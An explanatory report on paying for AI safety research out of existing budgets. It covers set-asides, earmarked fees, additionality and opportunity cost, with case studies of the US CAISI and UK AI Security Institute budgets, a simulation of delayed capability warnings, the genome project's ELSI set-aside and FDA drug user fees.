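# Funding AI safety research from redirected or existing budgets

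## What it means to fund safety work without new money

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause harm. The companies that build these systems do some of it, as do universities, charities and government institutes. Many proposals to expand this research call for new grants or new public spending. Others would use money, staff or computing power already committed to something else, such as a science agency's existing budget or the fees a developer already pays its auditors. These proposals appeal to people who doubt that new funds are coming, but they raise an accounting problem because existing money already has an owner and a planned use.

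### What safety work consists of and what it uses

*Safety research* covers two activities. The first is the search for methods that make models behave well, and its largest part is alignment research. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a February 2026 release from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes alignment research as steering advanced systems to act reliably as people intend. The second activity is evaluation, which means finding out what a model can do and tends to do, such as whether it could help an intruder break into a computer network. *Third-party assessment* is work in which an outside body tests or audits a developer's models or practices.

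*Capability research* is work meant to make AI models more able, and it overlaps with safety research. For example, a method that gets a model to follow instructions more faithfully may make it safer, and will probably also make it more useful to paying customers. *Capability spillover* is the extent to which work counted as safety research also makes models more able. It matters a good deal when a rule requires someone to spend a given sum on "safety".

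All this work uses staff, access to models, and *compute*, the computing power needed to train, test and run them. Some of it is cheap. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes a trial in which an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, built a simple breathing-exercise app and submitted it to Apple's App Store. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on development and submission and the rest on checking the status of Apple's review over ten days. The researchers also had to step in by hand, and the $1,000 does not include their time.

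Evaluation costs rise with the number of models and tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of a given level of performance had fallen steeply, but the cost of running benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) had held steady or risen. For some models, a run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair problems, cost thousands of dollars. The paper concludes that such costs are prohibitive for independent and academic evaluators. They are still small compared with the cost of building a model. Curl (2024) points out in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* that research on risks often needs only enough compute to test existing models and fine-tune them (train them a little further), rather than enough to train a large one from scratch.

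Money does not necessarily buy access to AI models. Developers decide who may examine their unreleased models, and Curl notes that companies are reluctant to share much with third parties because they fear rivals will use the access to train competing systems. Compute is also unevenly distributed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites a United Nations Development Programme figure that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources. Redirecting compute or access may therefore achieve something that a cash grant of the same nominal value would not.

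### Four ways to redirect resources

*Reallocation* means moving money, staff or compute from one use to another within an existing budget. A research director who moves ten engineers from product work to safety testing has reallocated staff, and can reverse the decision next month.

A *set-aside* is a rule that a fixed share of a budget must go to a named purpose. If a law reserves 5% of a science agency's budget for safety, the agency's managers can choose which safety projects to fund but cannot spend less than that share on them.

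A *rerouted payment* is one the payer would make anyway, but it goes through a different body, which chooses the recipient. For example, a developer that already pays a testing firm to examine its models could instead pay the same fee into a common pool, and the pool's managers, rather than the developer, would choose the tester.

An *earmarked charge* is a fee, premium or tax whose revenue the law reserves for a named purpose. Curl sketches one for an international AI body. About 45 companies have the resources to build their own foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products are built on). If each had to pay roughly $200,000 a year for a compulsory audit, the body would collect about $9 million, which he rounds to $10 million.

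The word "earmark" causes confusion in this area because it has two meanings. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, gives both in a glossary of federal budget terms: dedicating collections to a purpose by law, and designating part of a lump sum for a purpose. An earmarked charge fits the first meaning and a set-aside fits the second. The charge takes money from people outside the budget, while the set-aside takes it from other programmes within the budget.

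### Neutral for whom?

*Budget neutrality* is the condition that a scheme leaves a stated payer's total spending unchanged. The definition is incomplete until someone names the payer.

Governments tend to leave out costs that fall outside their own budgets. The familiar term in public finance is "deficit-neutral". AARP's *Deficit-neutral*, a glossary entry that draws on the Urban Institute, applies the term to proposals that pay for themselves over some budget period, for instance by raising taxes to match the new spending. Such a proposal is neutral for the treasury, but taxpayers pay more. Similarly, the White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026), a chapter of the President's budget for fiscal 2027, defines a cost as legislation or administrative action that increases the government's outlays or decreases its receipts. By that definition, a programme whose fees cover its spending costs nothing.

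A federal office might spend $10 million a year testing AI models and charge developers $10 million for it. The government subtracts almost all fees of this type from its spending, so the office would add $10 million to gross outlays and nothing to net outlays, the figure people usually quote. (For the whole government in 2025, the White House's *Offsetting Collections and Offsetting Receipts* (2026) puts gross outlays at $7,939 billion and net outlays at $7,011 billion.) The treasury would neither gain nor lose money, but the developers would be $10 million worse off, less whatever the testing is worth to them. The White House argues that charging regulated parties reduces the burden on the general taxpayer, but this moves the burden to the parties charged.

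Whether funding counts as new money also depends on which of the payer's totals is used. If the law classed the same fee as an ordinary receipt, like a tax, the deficit would still not change, but the government's recorded spending would rise by $10 million.

### What a redirected sum adds

Suppose an agency with a budget of 100 units spends 5 on safety and receives an order to spend 15. Its managers find 4 units of existing work, perhaps on software reliability, that they can describe as safety research. They relabel that work and move only 6 units from other projects, though on paper 10 units have moved.

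| | Before the order | After, as the agency reports it | After, under the old labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work | 5 | 15 | 11 |
| Other work | 95 | 85 | 89 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 |

*Additionality* is the part of the earmarked sum that increases spending on the purpose. Of the 15 units, the agency already counted 5 as safety spending and relabelled 4 more, so 6 are additional. The relabelling need not be dishonest, since the 4 units may have been safety work that nobody had counted. In that case, the agency was already spending 9 before the order, and the addition is still 6.

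*Opportunity cost* is the value of what the redirected money or compute would otherwise have produced. For this agency, it is the value of what the 6 units of other work would have yielded, which cannot be read from the table. The loss may be small if the managers cut their weakest projects, but it could be large if they cut the projects with the fewest defenders.

Money from outside can also fail to raise safety spending by its full amount, for a different reason. Suppose that, instead of an order, the agency receives a gift of 10 units that it must spend on safety, and it quietly moves its own 5 units of safety money to something else. Safety spending is now 10 rather than the 15 the donor expected, so only half of the gift is additional. *Fungibility* is the ease with which a payer can offset earmarked money by cutting its own spending on the same purpose. The agency cannot withdraw more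 than it was spending or about to spend on safety, so fungibility has little effect when that spending was close to zero.

Public finance has dealt with this problem for decades. GAO's *Federal Grants* (1996) examined how far federal grants add to American states' own spending rather than replace it. The usual remedy is *maintenance of effort*, a rule that earmarked money is available only if the recipient keeps up its earlier spending. Congress put such rules into the 2009 economic stimulus law to help prevent recipients from substituting federal funds for state, local or private ones, according to GAO's *Recovery Act* (2009). Under such a rule, the agency above would receive the gift only if it kept its own 5 units in place.

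In 1980, however, GAO found that matching and maintenance rules tied up state and local funds in more and more areas and so distorted recipients' own priorities. It wanted maintenance rules that would do more to stop substitution without penalising states that had cut spending for genuine reasons. Someone also has to check compliance, and GAO's *Disadvantaged Students* (2003) reviewed how six states did this for school funding. The rules also depend on a reliable figure for what the payer spent before. A state has a published budget with a line for schools, but safety research has no clear boundary, so both its definition and the resulting spending figure are open to argument.

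### The case for redirecting, and the case against

The main attraction of funding safety work without new money is speed. According to GAO's glossary, American agencies can generally shift funds within an account without new legal authority, although they often have to notify congressional committees. Moving money between accounts does require authority in law. New appropriations are slower because Congress rarely passes them on time. By the White House's count, it has enacted every regular spending bill by the start of the fiscal year for only three fiscal years since 1977. When the bills are late, agencies usually run on stopgap funding, and GAO notes that funding at the current rate does not let them start newly requested programmes unless Congress specifically allows it. Earmarked fees can also avoid the wait, since agencies can usually spend fees credited to their own accounts without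 a further vote.

New government money also depends on the budget schedule, while a research director with spare engineers can reassign them without waiting for a budget. In October 2026, days before its annual budget update, the British government outlined plans to expand its funding for AI safety, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UK Pledges More Funding to Guard Against AI Risks* (2026).

A set-aside that is a fixed share of a parent budget grows and shrinks with that budget. Supporters add that safety funding can then grow without anyone having to argue for it each year, but it can also fall without any decision about safety. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic science, had about $8.8 billion in fiscal 2026, and the President has requested $4.0 billion for 2027 (Liu 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). If NSF had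 a 5% set-aside for safety, that request would cut it from $440 million to $200 million.

The same budget illustrates the first objection, that redirection makes it hard to see who loses money. Liu reports that the Department of Energy announced $293 million for applying AI to scientific problems, while the proposed cut at NSF is $4.8 billion, some sixteen times as much. Anyone who saw only the first figure would wrongly conclude that total funding was rising. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, likewise reports both a large pledge and an official's admission that overall federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. None of this money is for safety, but a safety set-aside inside a shrinking budget would pose the same difficulty. Sometimes the loser is identified, as in *Trump to steer billions from universities to AI and individual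 scientists* (Chow, 2026), which describes a plan under which universities would lose money. More often, a rule specifies what must be funded and leaves managers to find the money. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, complains of laws that "loaded the agency with obligations and never sent the money".

The second objection is that managers may relabel existing projects as safety work. This is the simplest way for a manager told to reach 15 units to comply, and capability spillover makes it easy because so much ordinary engineering can pass for safety work. A new body funded with new money is less likely to do this because it has no older projects to rename.

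Redirected money also leaves safety work dependent on a funder who may have views about the results. OpenAI supplies £5.6 million of the £27 million in the British government's fund for alignment research, and it builds the kind of system being studied. Public money does not remove the problem. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites two former officials who said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre will mute its findings, while others think that the connection could bring it more money. The Associated Press report gives no instance of an altered finding. Curl suggests judging an international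 body by whether it could still perform its core functions if all voluntary contributions stopped. A safety team that depends on reallocated staff would fail this test, because the director who lent the engineers can take them back.

The agency example assumed that a legislature had fixed the budget at 100 units and that managers could only divide it. A company sets its own research budget, so it may respond to a required safety share by changing the total. Even where a formal budget-neutrality rule exists, people argue about who gets to apply it. Experimental projects in Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, are subject to federal budget-neutrality policies. The National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group, accused the Biden administration of changing those policies without transparency. Anyone assessing a scheme that promises safety research at no extra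 cost therefore has to ask whether the total really stays fixed and who decides that.

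## Public AI institutes paid from existing government budgets

Whether money for safety work came out of something else is easiest to check in government budgets, because governments publish both the totals and the parts. The United States and Britain each have a public institute that tests AI models, and each funds it from a science budget that also pays for many other things. The White House wants the American centre to grow even though the account that funds it is shrinking. British ministers planned to keep their institute's funding flat within a growing budget.

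### CAISI and the account it draws on

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended in September. That included $55 million for AI, $10 million of it for CAISI, according to a letter from House members published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a guide for grant seekers, lists the same $10 million for 2024 and 2025.

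This money is part of NIST's main laboratory account. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes the 2026 sum as "up to" $10 million, which is a maximum and does not guarantee a minimum as a set-aside would have.

The centre also has $10 million, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, an existing programme for upgrading federal computer systems. The Institute for Progress calls this a loan and notes that it was mainly for evaluating models and helping agencies adopt them safely, a narrower purpose than CAISI's present one. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* records a 2025 transfer of $4.3 million from the General Services Administration, which runs the fund. This is probably the first instalment. Any amount NIST has to repay is in effect borrowed from CAISI's later budgets.

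It is hard to tell what NIST gave up for the original $10 million, partly because it has since changed its budget headings. The 2027 request divides the laboratory account into seven new programmes, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). NIST has restated its 2025 and 2026 figures under the new headings, so the years from 2025 onwards can be compared. The table leaves out projects that Congress directs to named recipients.

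| NIST laboratory funding ($ million) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, including CAISI | 51.0 | 56.0 | 73.0 |
| Quantum science | 62.0 | 90.0 | 62.0 |
| Biotechnology | 41.1 | 57.4 | 38.0 |
| Core measurement science and services | 388.8 | 332.0 | 284.7 |
| Communications and cybersecurity | 135.2 | 135.2 | 128.1 |
| Other laboratory work | 179.1 | 173.3 | 143.3 |
| Total | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 |

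Between 2025 and 2026 the total fell by only about 1.5%. AI, quantum science and biotechnology together gained $49 million and core measurement lost $57 million, which is close to a pure reallocation, although CAISI's $10 million stayed the same.

In the 2027 request, the total is no longer roughly fixed. Measured against a 2026 base adjusted for inflation, CAISI would get $16 million more and the other programmes in the table would lose $145 million. Cancelling CAISI's increase would therefore offset only about a ninth of those cuts. NIST as a whole would lose $993 million, which the White House justified as a reduction in "wasteful spending", according to Government Executive (2026). Most of that loss comes from removing $663 million in projects that Congress had directed and ending a $175 million programme for small manufacturers.

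In the quantum programme, for example, much of the loss would fall on people outside the agency. NIST would keep all 130 of its quantum posts but cut $29.5 million from the programme's other spending, including $12.3 million from grants and $4.6 million from research contracts.

For CAISI, the request would raise the budget from $11 million to $27 million and add 34 posts. (*NIST Budget Update*, a June 2026 presentation by NIST officials Gates and Szakal, gives $28 million, apparently because it assigns CAISI an inflation adjustment meant for the whole AI budget line.) Of the extra $16 million, NIST assigns $11 million to rapid testing of American and foreign systems and $5 million to research and published evaluations. It expects to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it, rising to twelve and five by 2029. These targets don't measure how thorough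 the tests are or whether anyone acts on the reports.

Not all of CAISI's funding goes to safety research, also. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for the centre. Three are the spread of AI through the American economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, and competition with China. The other two, secure deployment and protecting American systems from adversaries, are closer to safety work.

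Congress had not settled the 2027 figures when NIST's officials gave their presentation. The House draft they described restored $275 million for projects chosen by members, but gave the laboratories $725 million, slightly less than the White House requested.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which funds it through a line in its research budget. Ministers gave its forerunner, a taskforce they set up in 2023, an initial £100 million. DSIT allocated £66 million for 2025/26, which it described as continued investment.

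The next settlement cut the institute's funding by £6 million a year before inflation, despite its £240 million headline figure. That sum was part of the £2 billion the government announced for its AI Opportunities Action Plan, as Civil Service World reported in *Spending Review*. DSIT (2025) spreads it evenly over the four years to 2029/30, at £60 million a year, to "maintain current operations". DSIT's overall research budget was to grow in real terms and total £58.5 billion over the same four years, of which the institute would receive about 0.4%. DSIT estimated that funding for quantum technology would rise by £223.5 million in 2026/27 alone. The government's October 2026 plans to expand AI safety funding came after these allocations.

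The institute studies what advanced AI can do, and develops and tests ways to reduce the risks. It also funds outside researchers. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme of grants worth up to £200,000 each.

DSIT calls its published allocations a guide. It intends to move some money between years, reassign funds when a programme underspends, and cut back work that is not delivering. An institute that costs £60 million could gain a lot from one large underspend elsewhere in the department, but DSIT could also move or cut the institute's own budget.

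### How an American agency moves money without a new vote

*Reprogramming* is the American term for moving money within one appropriation account. CAISI and NIST's quantum programme share an account, so NIST could in principle move money between them. Its officials would first write the change into their spending plan. The Commerce Department and the White House budget office review that plan, and Congress approves it before the money reaches NIST (Szakal, 2025, *NIST Budget Update*). For changes later in the year, the fiscal 2024 spending act for Commerce required agencies to give the appropriations committees 15 days' notice before adding more than $500,000 or 10% to a programme, whichever was less. For a centre with an $11 million budget, the lower figure is $500,000, so almost any useful addition would require notice. The committees cannot formally veto the change at that point, but they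 write the agency's next budget. The money must also stay within the purposes Congress set for the account.

A *transfer* between accounts needs its own legal authority. Under the 2024 act, Commerce could move up to 5% of any of its appropriations to another, as long as the receiving appropriation grew by no more than 10%. Applied to the 2026 laboratory account, including the projects Congress directed, the 10% limit would be about $125 million. Commerce could thus legally give CAISI several times its present budget if it were willing to take the money from its other bureaus.

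Other agencies can also pay CAISI for work under the Economy Act of 1932, which lets an agency order services from another if it has the money, judges the order to be in the government's interest, and cannot get the work as cheaply or conveniently from a private firm. A defence agency could, for instance, pay CAISI to test a model it planned to use. CAISI could charge only what the work cost, and the buyer's money would keep its original purpose and expiry date. Because such orders pay for particular tests, they are a poor way to build a permanent staff.

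The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities, state governments and some non-profits, but not companies, lend staff to a federal agency for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. Federal agencies can also lend staff to each other, but GAO ruled in 1985 that they generally may not do so free of charge, because the lender would be spending its appropriation on another agency's work. It made exceptions for loans that also serve the lender's own mission and for those with a negligible cost. Lending CAISI an Energy Department weapons scientist to help write a test of nuclear knowledge would probably qualify. The government's total spending would not change, but the Energy Department would have one fewer scientist during the loan.

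The law on donated compute is less clear. The Commerce Secretary may accept gifts of property that help the department's work, but federal law generally forbids agencies from accepting voluntary services, and time on a company's servers looks more like a service than property. A formal research agreement is safer, because a 1986 law allows a federal laboratory to accept staff, services and equipment from a research partner, although the laboratory may not pay the partner. The practical difficulty is that the organisations with the most compute to give away include the developers whose models CAISI tests.

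### What CAISI would need, and where it could come from

The Institute for Progress puts CAISI's current budget at about $15 million a year, which is the $10 million appropriation plus half of the modernisation loan. It estimates that the centre would need $26 million a year for a limited version of its duties and at least $84 million for all its tasks under the government's July 2025 AI Action Plan. The 2027 request is close to the amount needed for the limited version.

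The Institute for Progress reached its $84 million figure by sorting CAISI's duties into four groups and estimating the staff needed for each. Bringing technical experts into government would cost $3.5 million, developing evaluations and standards $24.6 million, monitoring AI and running the evaluations $13.7 million, and sharing results and working with industry and foreign partners $10.2 million. These total $52 million, and the remaining $32 million covers managers, support staff, overheads, outside contracts and compute.

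The result depends heavily on what CAISI would have to pay its staff. The estimate assumes a salary of $195,200 for each technical post, or about $350,000 with benefits and other costs. In NIST's own request, salaries for new research posts range from $144,000 to $169,000. Compute is a much smaller part of the estimate, at 8% of staff and overhead costs, which implies a little under $6 million of the $84 million.

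They based their staffing figures on conversations with members of leading evaluation organisations and on comparisons with bodies such as the British institute. The estimate could be high, because people who do this work for a living may well think more of it is needed. The authors also calculate that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government's budget. That is weak evidence of need, because a test for dangerous biological knowledge does not cost proportionally more to write in a country with a larger government.

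Some of the proposed remedies would give CAISI money from outside the government, and others would take it from a neighbour.

| Remedy | Where the money would come from |
|---|---|
| A larger appropriation for 2027 | New money for NIST only if Congress also raises NIST's total |
| A NIST Foundation, created by the proposed EPIC Act | Gifts from companies and charities, which might otherwise have gone elsewhere |
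| A shift within NIST's laboratory account | NIST's other research |
| Commerce's Non-Recurring Expenses Fund | Other one-off projects in the department |
| Orders and borrowed staff from other agencies | Those agencies' budgets |
| A larger White House request for 2028 | No money until Congress acts on it |

The shift within NIST would provide more money than any other option that would not need a vote. The Institute for Progress puts the laboratory account at about $1.1 billion and considers roughly 70% of it flexible. Even so, raising CAISI's budget from the requested $27 million to $84 million would take $57 million. That is about 8% of the laboratory funding in the 2027 request, and nearly as much as the request would leave for the quantum programme.

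The other sources are smaller or temporary. The expenses fund typically has tens of millions of dollars a year, and the Institute for Progress suggests using it for one-time investments or as temporary funding until Congress provides more. The institute expects that orders and borrowed staff would not be enough even for the limited version of CAISI.

### How a small budget can delay a warning

More money for CAISI would mean more tests, but their value depends partly on whether they reveal a danger sooner. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025), a short paper from the AIES conference on AI ethics, simulates this.

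Bova began with data on the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. He assumed that this length doubles about every seven months and projected the models' ability at three-month intervals from 2025 to 2030. He then estimated the cost of testing and found that doubling a task's length roughly doubles the cost of running it.

In his model, a full evaluation covers tasks ranging from those the AI system completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time. An evaluator who cannot afford the full evaluation drops the hardest tasks first. Each doubling in task length doubles the cost, so most of the money goes to the hardest tasks. Halving the budget therefore removes only roughly the top doubling in task length, at least when the test covers a wide range.

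The simulated evaluator tries to detect when AI systems reach a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a person about 12 days (2^20 seconds). Bova compared two ways of scoring the results. One, which resembles ordinary practice, is a weighted sum of success rates that gives harder tasks more weight. It gives the warning on time when the budget is close to full, but as the budget shrinks, the warning comes late and is increasingly likely not to come at all before 2030. A system cannot earn points on hard tasks that the evaluator has dropped, so its score stays below the threshold even after its ability has passed that level.

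The other method fits a curve to how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, then finds the length at which it reaches 50%. Bova found no such delay with this method, even under large cuts, because the easier tasks still provide enough data to fit the curve. An institute short of money might therefore gain more from a better scoring method than from a modest budget increase. However, the institute must know how long each task takes a person, and measuring that also costs money.

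The simulation makes some large simplifications. Bova gave every future system a curve of the same steepness, although he found that steepness varied considerably in the data. The curve method works partly because his simulated systems follow such a curve exactly, while a real system might do better or worse on very long tasks than its results on shorter ones suggest. The simulation includes the cost of running the model but leaves out staff budgets and the time available before a model's release, which Bova names as future extensions. If models improve faster than he assumed, a fixed budget will fall behind sooner. The results give a reason to expect late warnings from an underfunded institute that scores its tests in the ordinary way, but they don't show how late CAISI's warnings would be at $15 million.

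### Whether the displaced work was worth more

The obvious objection to reallocation is that it takes money from other science. If the 2027 request passes, funding for NIST's core measurement work will have fallen two years in a row, as the table above shows. That work includes the calibration services that manufacturers and other laboratories rely on. Few people would notice a gradual decline in it until something stopped working properly.

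One reply is that CAISI is too small to have caused the damage. The larger argument is that developers and charities will not pay for enough safety work. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes the slow progress of AI assurance (checking that systems are reliable and safe) as a market failure that the federal government can correct. It cites the National Institutes of Health, whose investment in biotechnology increased innovation without crowding out private money. This is a good argument for public spending on AI safety, but a weaker one for taking the money from other science, because private firms also tend to underfund measurement research and quantum physics, and the NIH example shows what ordinary public science can achieve.

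So the two uses have to be compared on value, but nobody knows how much harm a given amount of safety work prevents. Break-even analysis instead calculates how large the effect would have to be for the spending to pay for itself, and readers can then judge whether an effect of that size is plausible. RAND researchers used this method in 2026 to study whether a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI could be justified across a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026).

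To test a reallocation, the method has to compare the benefit of the safety work with its opportunity cost, which is usually higher than the amount spent, the comparison used for new money. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research spending generates £8 of net benefits in the long run, or about £9 before subtracting the pound itself. If NIST's displaced research were equally productive, each year's extra $16 million for CAISI would have to prevent about $144 million of expected harm.

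*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, cites earlier work that drew on cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. That work found that plausible AI incidents could cost anything from millions of dollars to billions or more. The table shows how much the $16 million would have to reduce the yearly chance of one such incident to be justified.

| Cost of the incident | Reduction needed, new money | Reduction needed, redirected money |
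|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 16 percentage points | Impossible |
| $1 billion | 1.6 points | 14.4 points |
| $10 billion | 0.16 points | 1.44 points |

On these figures, redirecting the money makes sense only if CAISI's work bears on very costly incidents, or on many smaller ones at once. This conclusion depends heavily on the £8 estimate, which is a British average from a department with a research budget to defend. A laboratory's least valuable project is also worth less than its average one, so if managers moved money only from their weakest projects, CAISI's work would need to achieve much less to justify the move. But NIST describes the proposed reductions in its quantum and biotechnology programmes as "across the board", so the average may be a reasonable guide to what those programmes would lose.

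Jackson also argues that a country's ability to withstand AI incidents depends more on how people deploy models than on how developers build them, and that firms, infrastructure operators and local governments can all contribute to it. If he is right, testing frontier models has to compete for funding with other ways of preventing the same harm, as well as with quantum physics.

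## Two older schemes: a share of the genome budget and fees paid by drug makers

The American and British AI institutes are too new to show how redirecting money works over decades, but two other American schemes have each run for more than thirty years. Government genome researchers spend a fixed share of the budget Congress sets for them on studying the social effects of their science. Drug makers pay for the official review of their products out of revenue they could have used for anything.

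### A fixed share of the genome budget

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, mapped and sequenced the human genome. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy led the American effort. In October 1988 James Watson, the project's first director at NIH, told a press conference that part of the budget would pay for research on the project's effects on society (Dolan, Lee and Cho, *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, 2022). This research became known as ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications. Jean McEwen, who later directed the ELSI programme, wrote that it began "almost as an afterthought", according to NHGRI (2014), the NIH institute that inherited the project.

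NIH started with a 3% share of its genome budget and reached 5% in 1991. The Department of Energy had no set-aside until a 1989 hearing, when Senator Al Gore told an official that the department's decision on the matter would show how seriously to take it. The department then spent a steady 3% but eventually closed its programme.

In 1993 Congress wrote NIH's share into law, requiring "not less than 5 percent". The one exception, in *42 U.S.C. § 285s. Purpose of Institute*, is for a year when the director certifies to two congressional committees that too few proposals meet the legal requirements for funding. Without such a clause, a fixed share could force a funder to support weak projects when good proposals are scarce.

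In practice the minimum has worked almost as a target. Between 2018 and 2021, ELSI research received between 5.1% and 5.4% of the budget NHGRI uses to calculate the share. Because that budget grew, the programme's funding rose from $1.57 million in fiscal 1990 to $23.5 million in fiscal 2023. The 2023 figure comes from NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). NHGRI applies the 5% to its extramural budget, which pays for research outside the institute, but the statute refers to the money appropriated for the institute's general purposes, which seems to be a larger sum. Anyone drafting a set-aside therefore has to define the total as carefully as the percentage.

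Early grants covered fairness in insurance and employment, privacy, and the introduction of genetic tests into medicine. Hoke's *Active and Recently Completed NIH ELSI Research Projects* lists a University of Pennsylvania grant to study how much couples want to know about the risk of cystic fibrosis. By September 1991, NIH had paid for 25 research grants and ten conferences. In 2020, about two thirds of the money went to projects that outside researchers had proposed, and the rest went to projects that the programme's managers had initiated. About $4 million of that year's $22 million went to training.

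Nearly all of this spending probably added to total funding for the subject, because NIH had little earlier spending on it to cut. Dolan and colleagues found virtually no earlier literature on the social effects of a new technology, apart from narrow technology assessments and some sociological work. *Adapt or perish?*, a study of European and American funding in this field, describes NIH as suddenly becoming the world's largest public funder of bioethics research.

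Genome scientists bore the cost, since up to 5% of the grant money no longer went to mapping and sequencing. Some of them questioned whether this was a good use of project funds. Their net loss may have been smaller, however. Watson later said of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked" (quoted in *Grand Challenges in Global Health*). If public hostility would otherwise have led Congress to cut the project's budget, the set-aside partly paid for itself, though nobody can measure by how much. Bioethicists worried that the new grants might draw scholars away from other pressing questions in medicine.

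### Whether the research could constrain its funder

Critics have long argued that research funded by the project it studies will seldom hinder that project. Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired the ELSI working group from 1995, reported that Watson had told a meeting he "wanted a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done". Andrews had fallen out with the project's leaders by the time she published this, so she is not a neutral witness, but Watson's remark about being attacked lends some support to her account.

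The working group advised on grants and drafted policy options. In early 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed its plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Andrews resigned in February, complaining that Collins's centre was interfering in the group's budget and its public positions. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy was limited because it was not a free-standing commission. Troy Duster, the sociologist who temporarily replaced Andrews, wanted the group to be autonomous. He also thought the 95-to-5 split absurd and suggested 50:50, a larger share than the one third of research budgets that some researchers want AI developers to spend on safety.

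Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy then commissioned an outside review. The reviewers concluded that the group's mandate was too broad for one body and recommended moving some of its policy work to a committee under the health secretary. The remaining members resigned, and by 1997 the group had stopped advising on grants and coordinating policy options, though the grants continued. The 1993 law had fixed how much NIH must spend but did not protect the working group from the officials who ran the genome programme.

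Evaluators had other complaints. In 1992 a House committee judged that the programmes mainly supported academic research, and recommended using some of the grant money for an advisory commission. A planning group reported in 2000 that very few grants had gone to legal, philosophical or economic analysis. Advisers wrote in 2005 that a grant programme inside a federal agency could not legally make specific policy recommendations to the nation. Another outside panel, whose evaluation NHGRI published, thought the programme still used too narrow a range of research methods. As Dolan and colleagues summarise them, these evaluations mostly concern how well the programme ran, and give little evidence on whether it changed the course of genome science.

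Defenders reply that ELSI research contributed to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 and to the Supreme Court's decision against Myriad Genetics, a company that had claimed patents on human genes. They also credit it with improving consent forms for genomic studies and informing NIH's rules on sharing genetic data. Dolan and colleagues supply much of this list. Their paper comes partly from a centre that the programme funds, but they also think NIH is the wrong place to make national science policy.

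Most of these results restrict insurers, employers or patent holders. The rules on consent and data sharing do bind researchers in the field that funded the programme, but nothing on the list slowed the sequencing or changed its direction. The philosopher Philip Kitcher similarly criticised the programme for studying the later social effects of the research too much and doing too little to steer the research itself. He also argued that placing the programme inside the genome project ruled out truly independent analysis.

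Eric Juengst, another defender, called the programme an "un-commission". Any American scholar could compete for its money, and its researchers could follow the science as it developed. A commission would have had more authority but, in 1990, hardly any research to draw on. A fixed share of a project's budget can also pay for work that the project does not control. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* proposes this for research on deliberately altering the climate, with 5% of the total budget going to independent ELSI work.

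### What drug makers pay, and what depends on it

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug may be sold in the United States. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, it charges drug makers for much of the cost of that decision. A company pays one fee when it submits an application, or half that fee if approval does not require clinical data. It then pays an annual "program fee" for each approved product, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, which describes both fees.

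Each year, FDA uses a formula in the law to calculate how much it needs to collect. It sets the rates so that application fees should bring in 20% of the total and program fees 80%. In fiscal 2025 it collected $293 million from the equivalent of 68 full applications, about $4.3 million each, and $1,123 million from 2,781 products, about $404,000 each. It charged nothing for the equivalent of another 51 full applications, mostly because they were for rare disease drugs or came from small companies applying for the first time. For 2026, FDA raised the application fee by 8.6% and the program fee by 9.5%, according to Lachman Consultants' *FY 2026 PDUFA Fees* (2025).

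Fees paid for 77% of FDA's human drug reviews in fiscal 2025, or $1,360 million of the $1,759 million spent. In 2008 they covered about half of a $680 million budget. The scheme costs the treasury nothing extra, but drug makers' payments to it grew from $329 million in its first five years to $5.3 billion between 2018 and 2022.

The fees give an FDA reviewer little reason to favour a particular company. FDA pools the money, and a company owes the application fee whether or not FDA approves its drug. An extra approval adds a product that pays a fee each year, but FDA sets the annual total first, so the main effect is to spread that total over more products. Some proposals for paying AI assessors would also pool the money.

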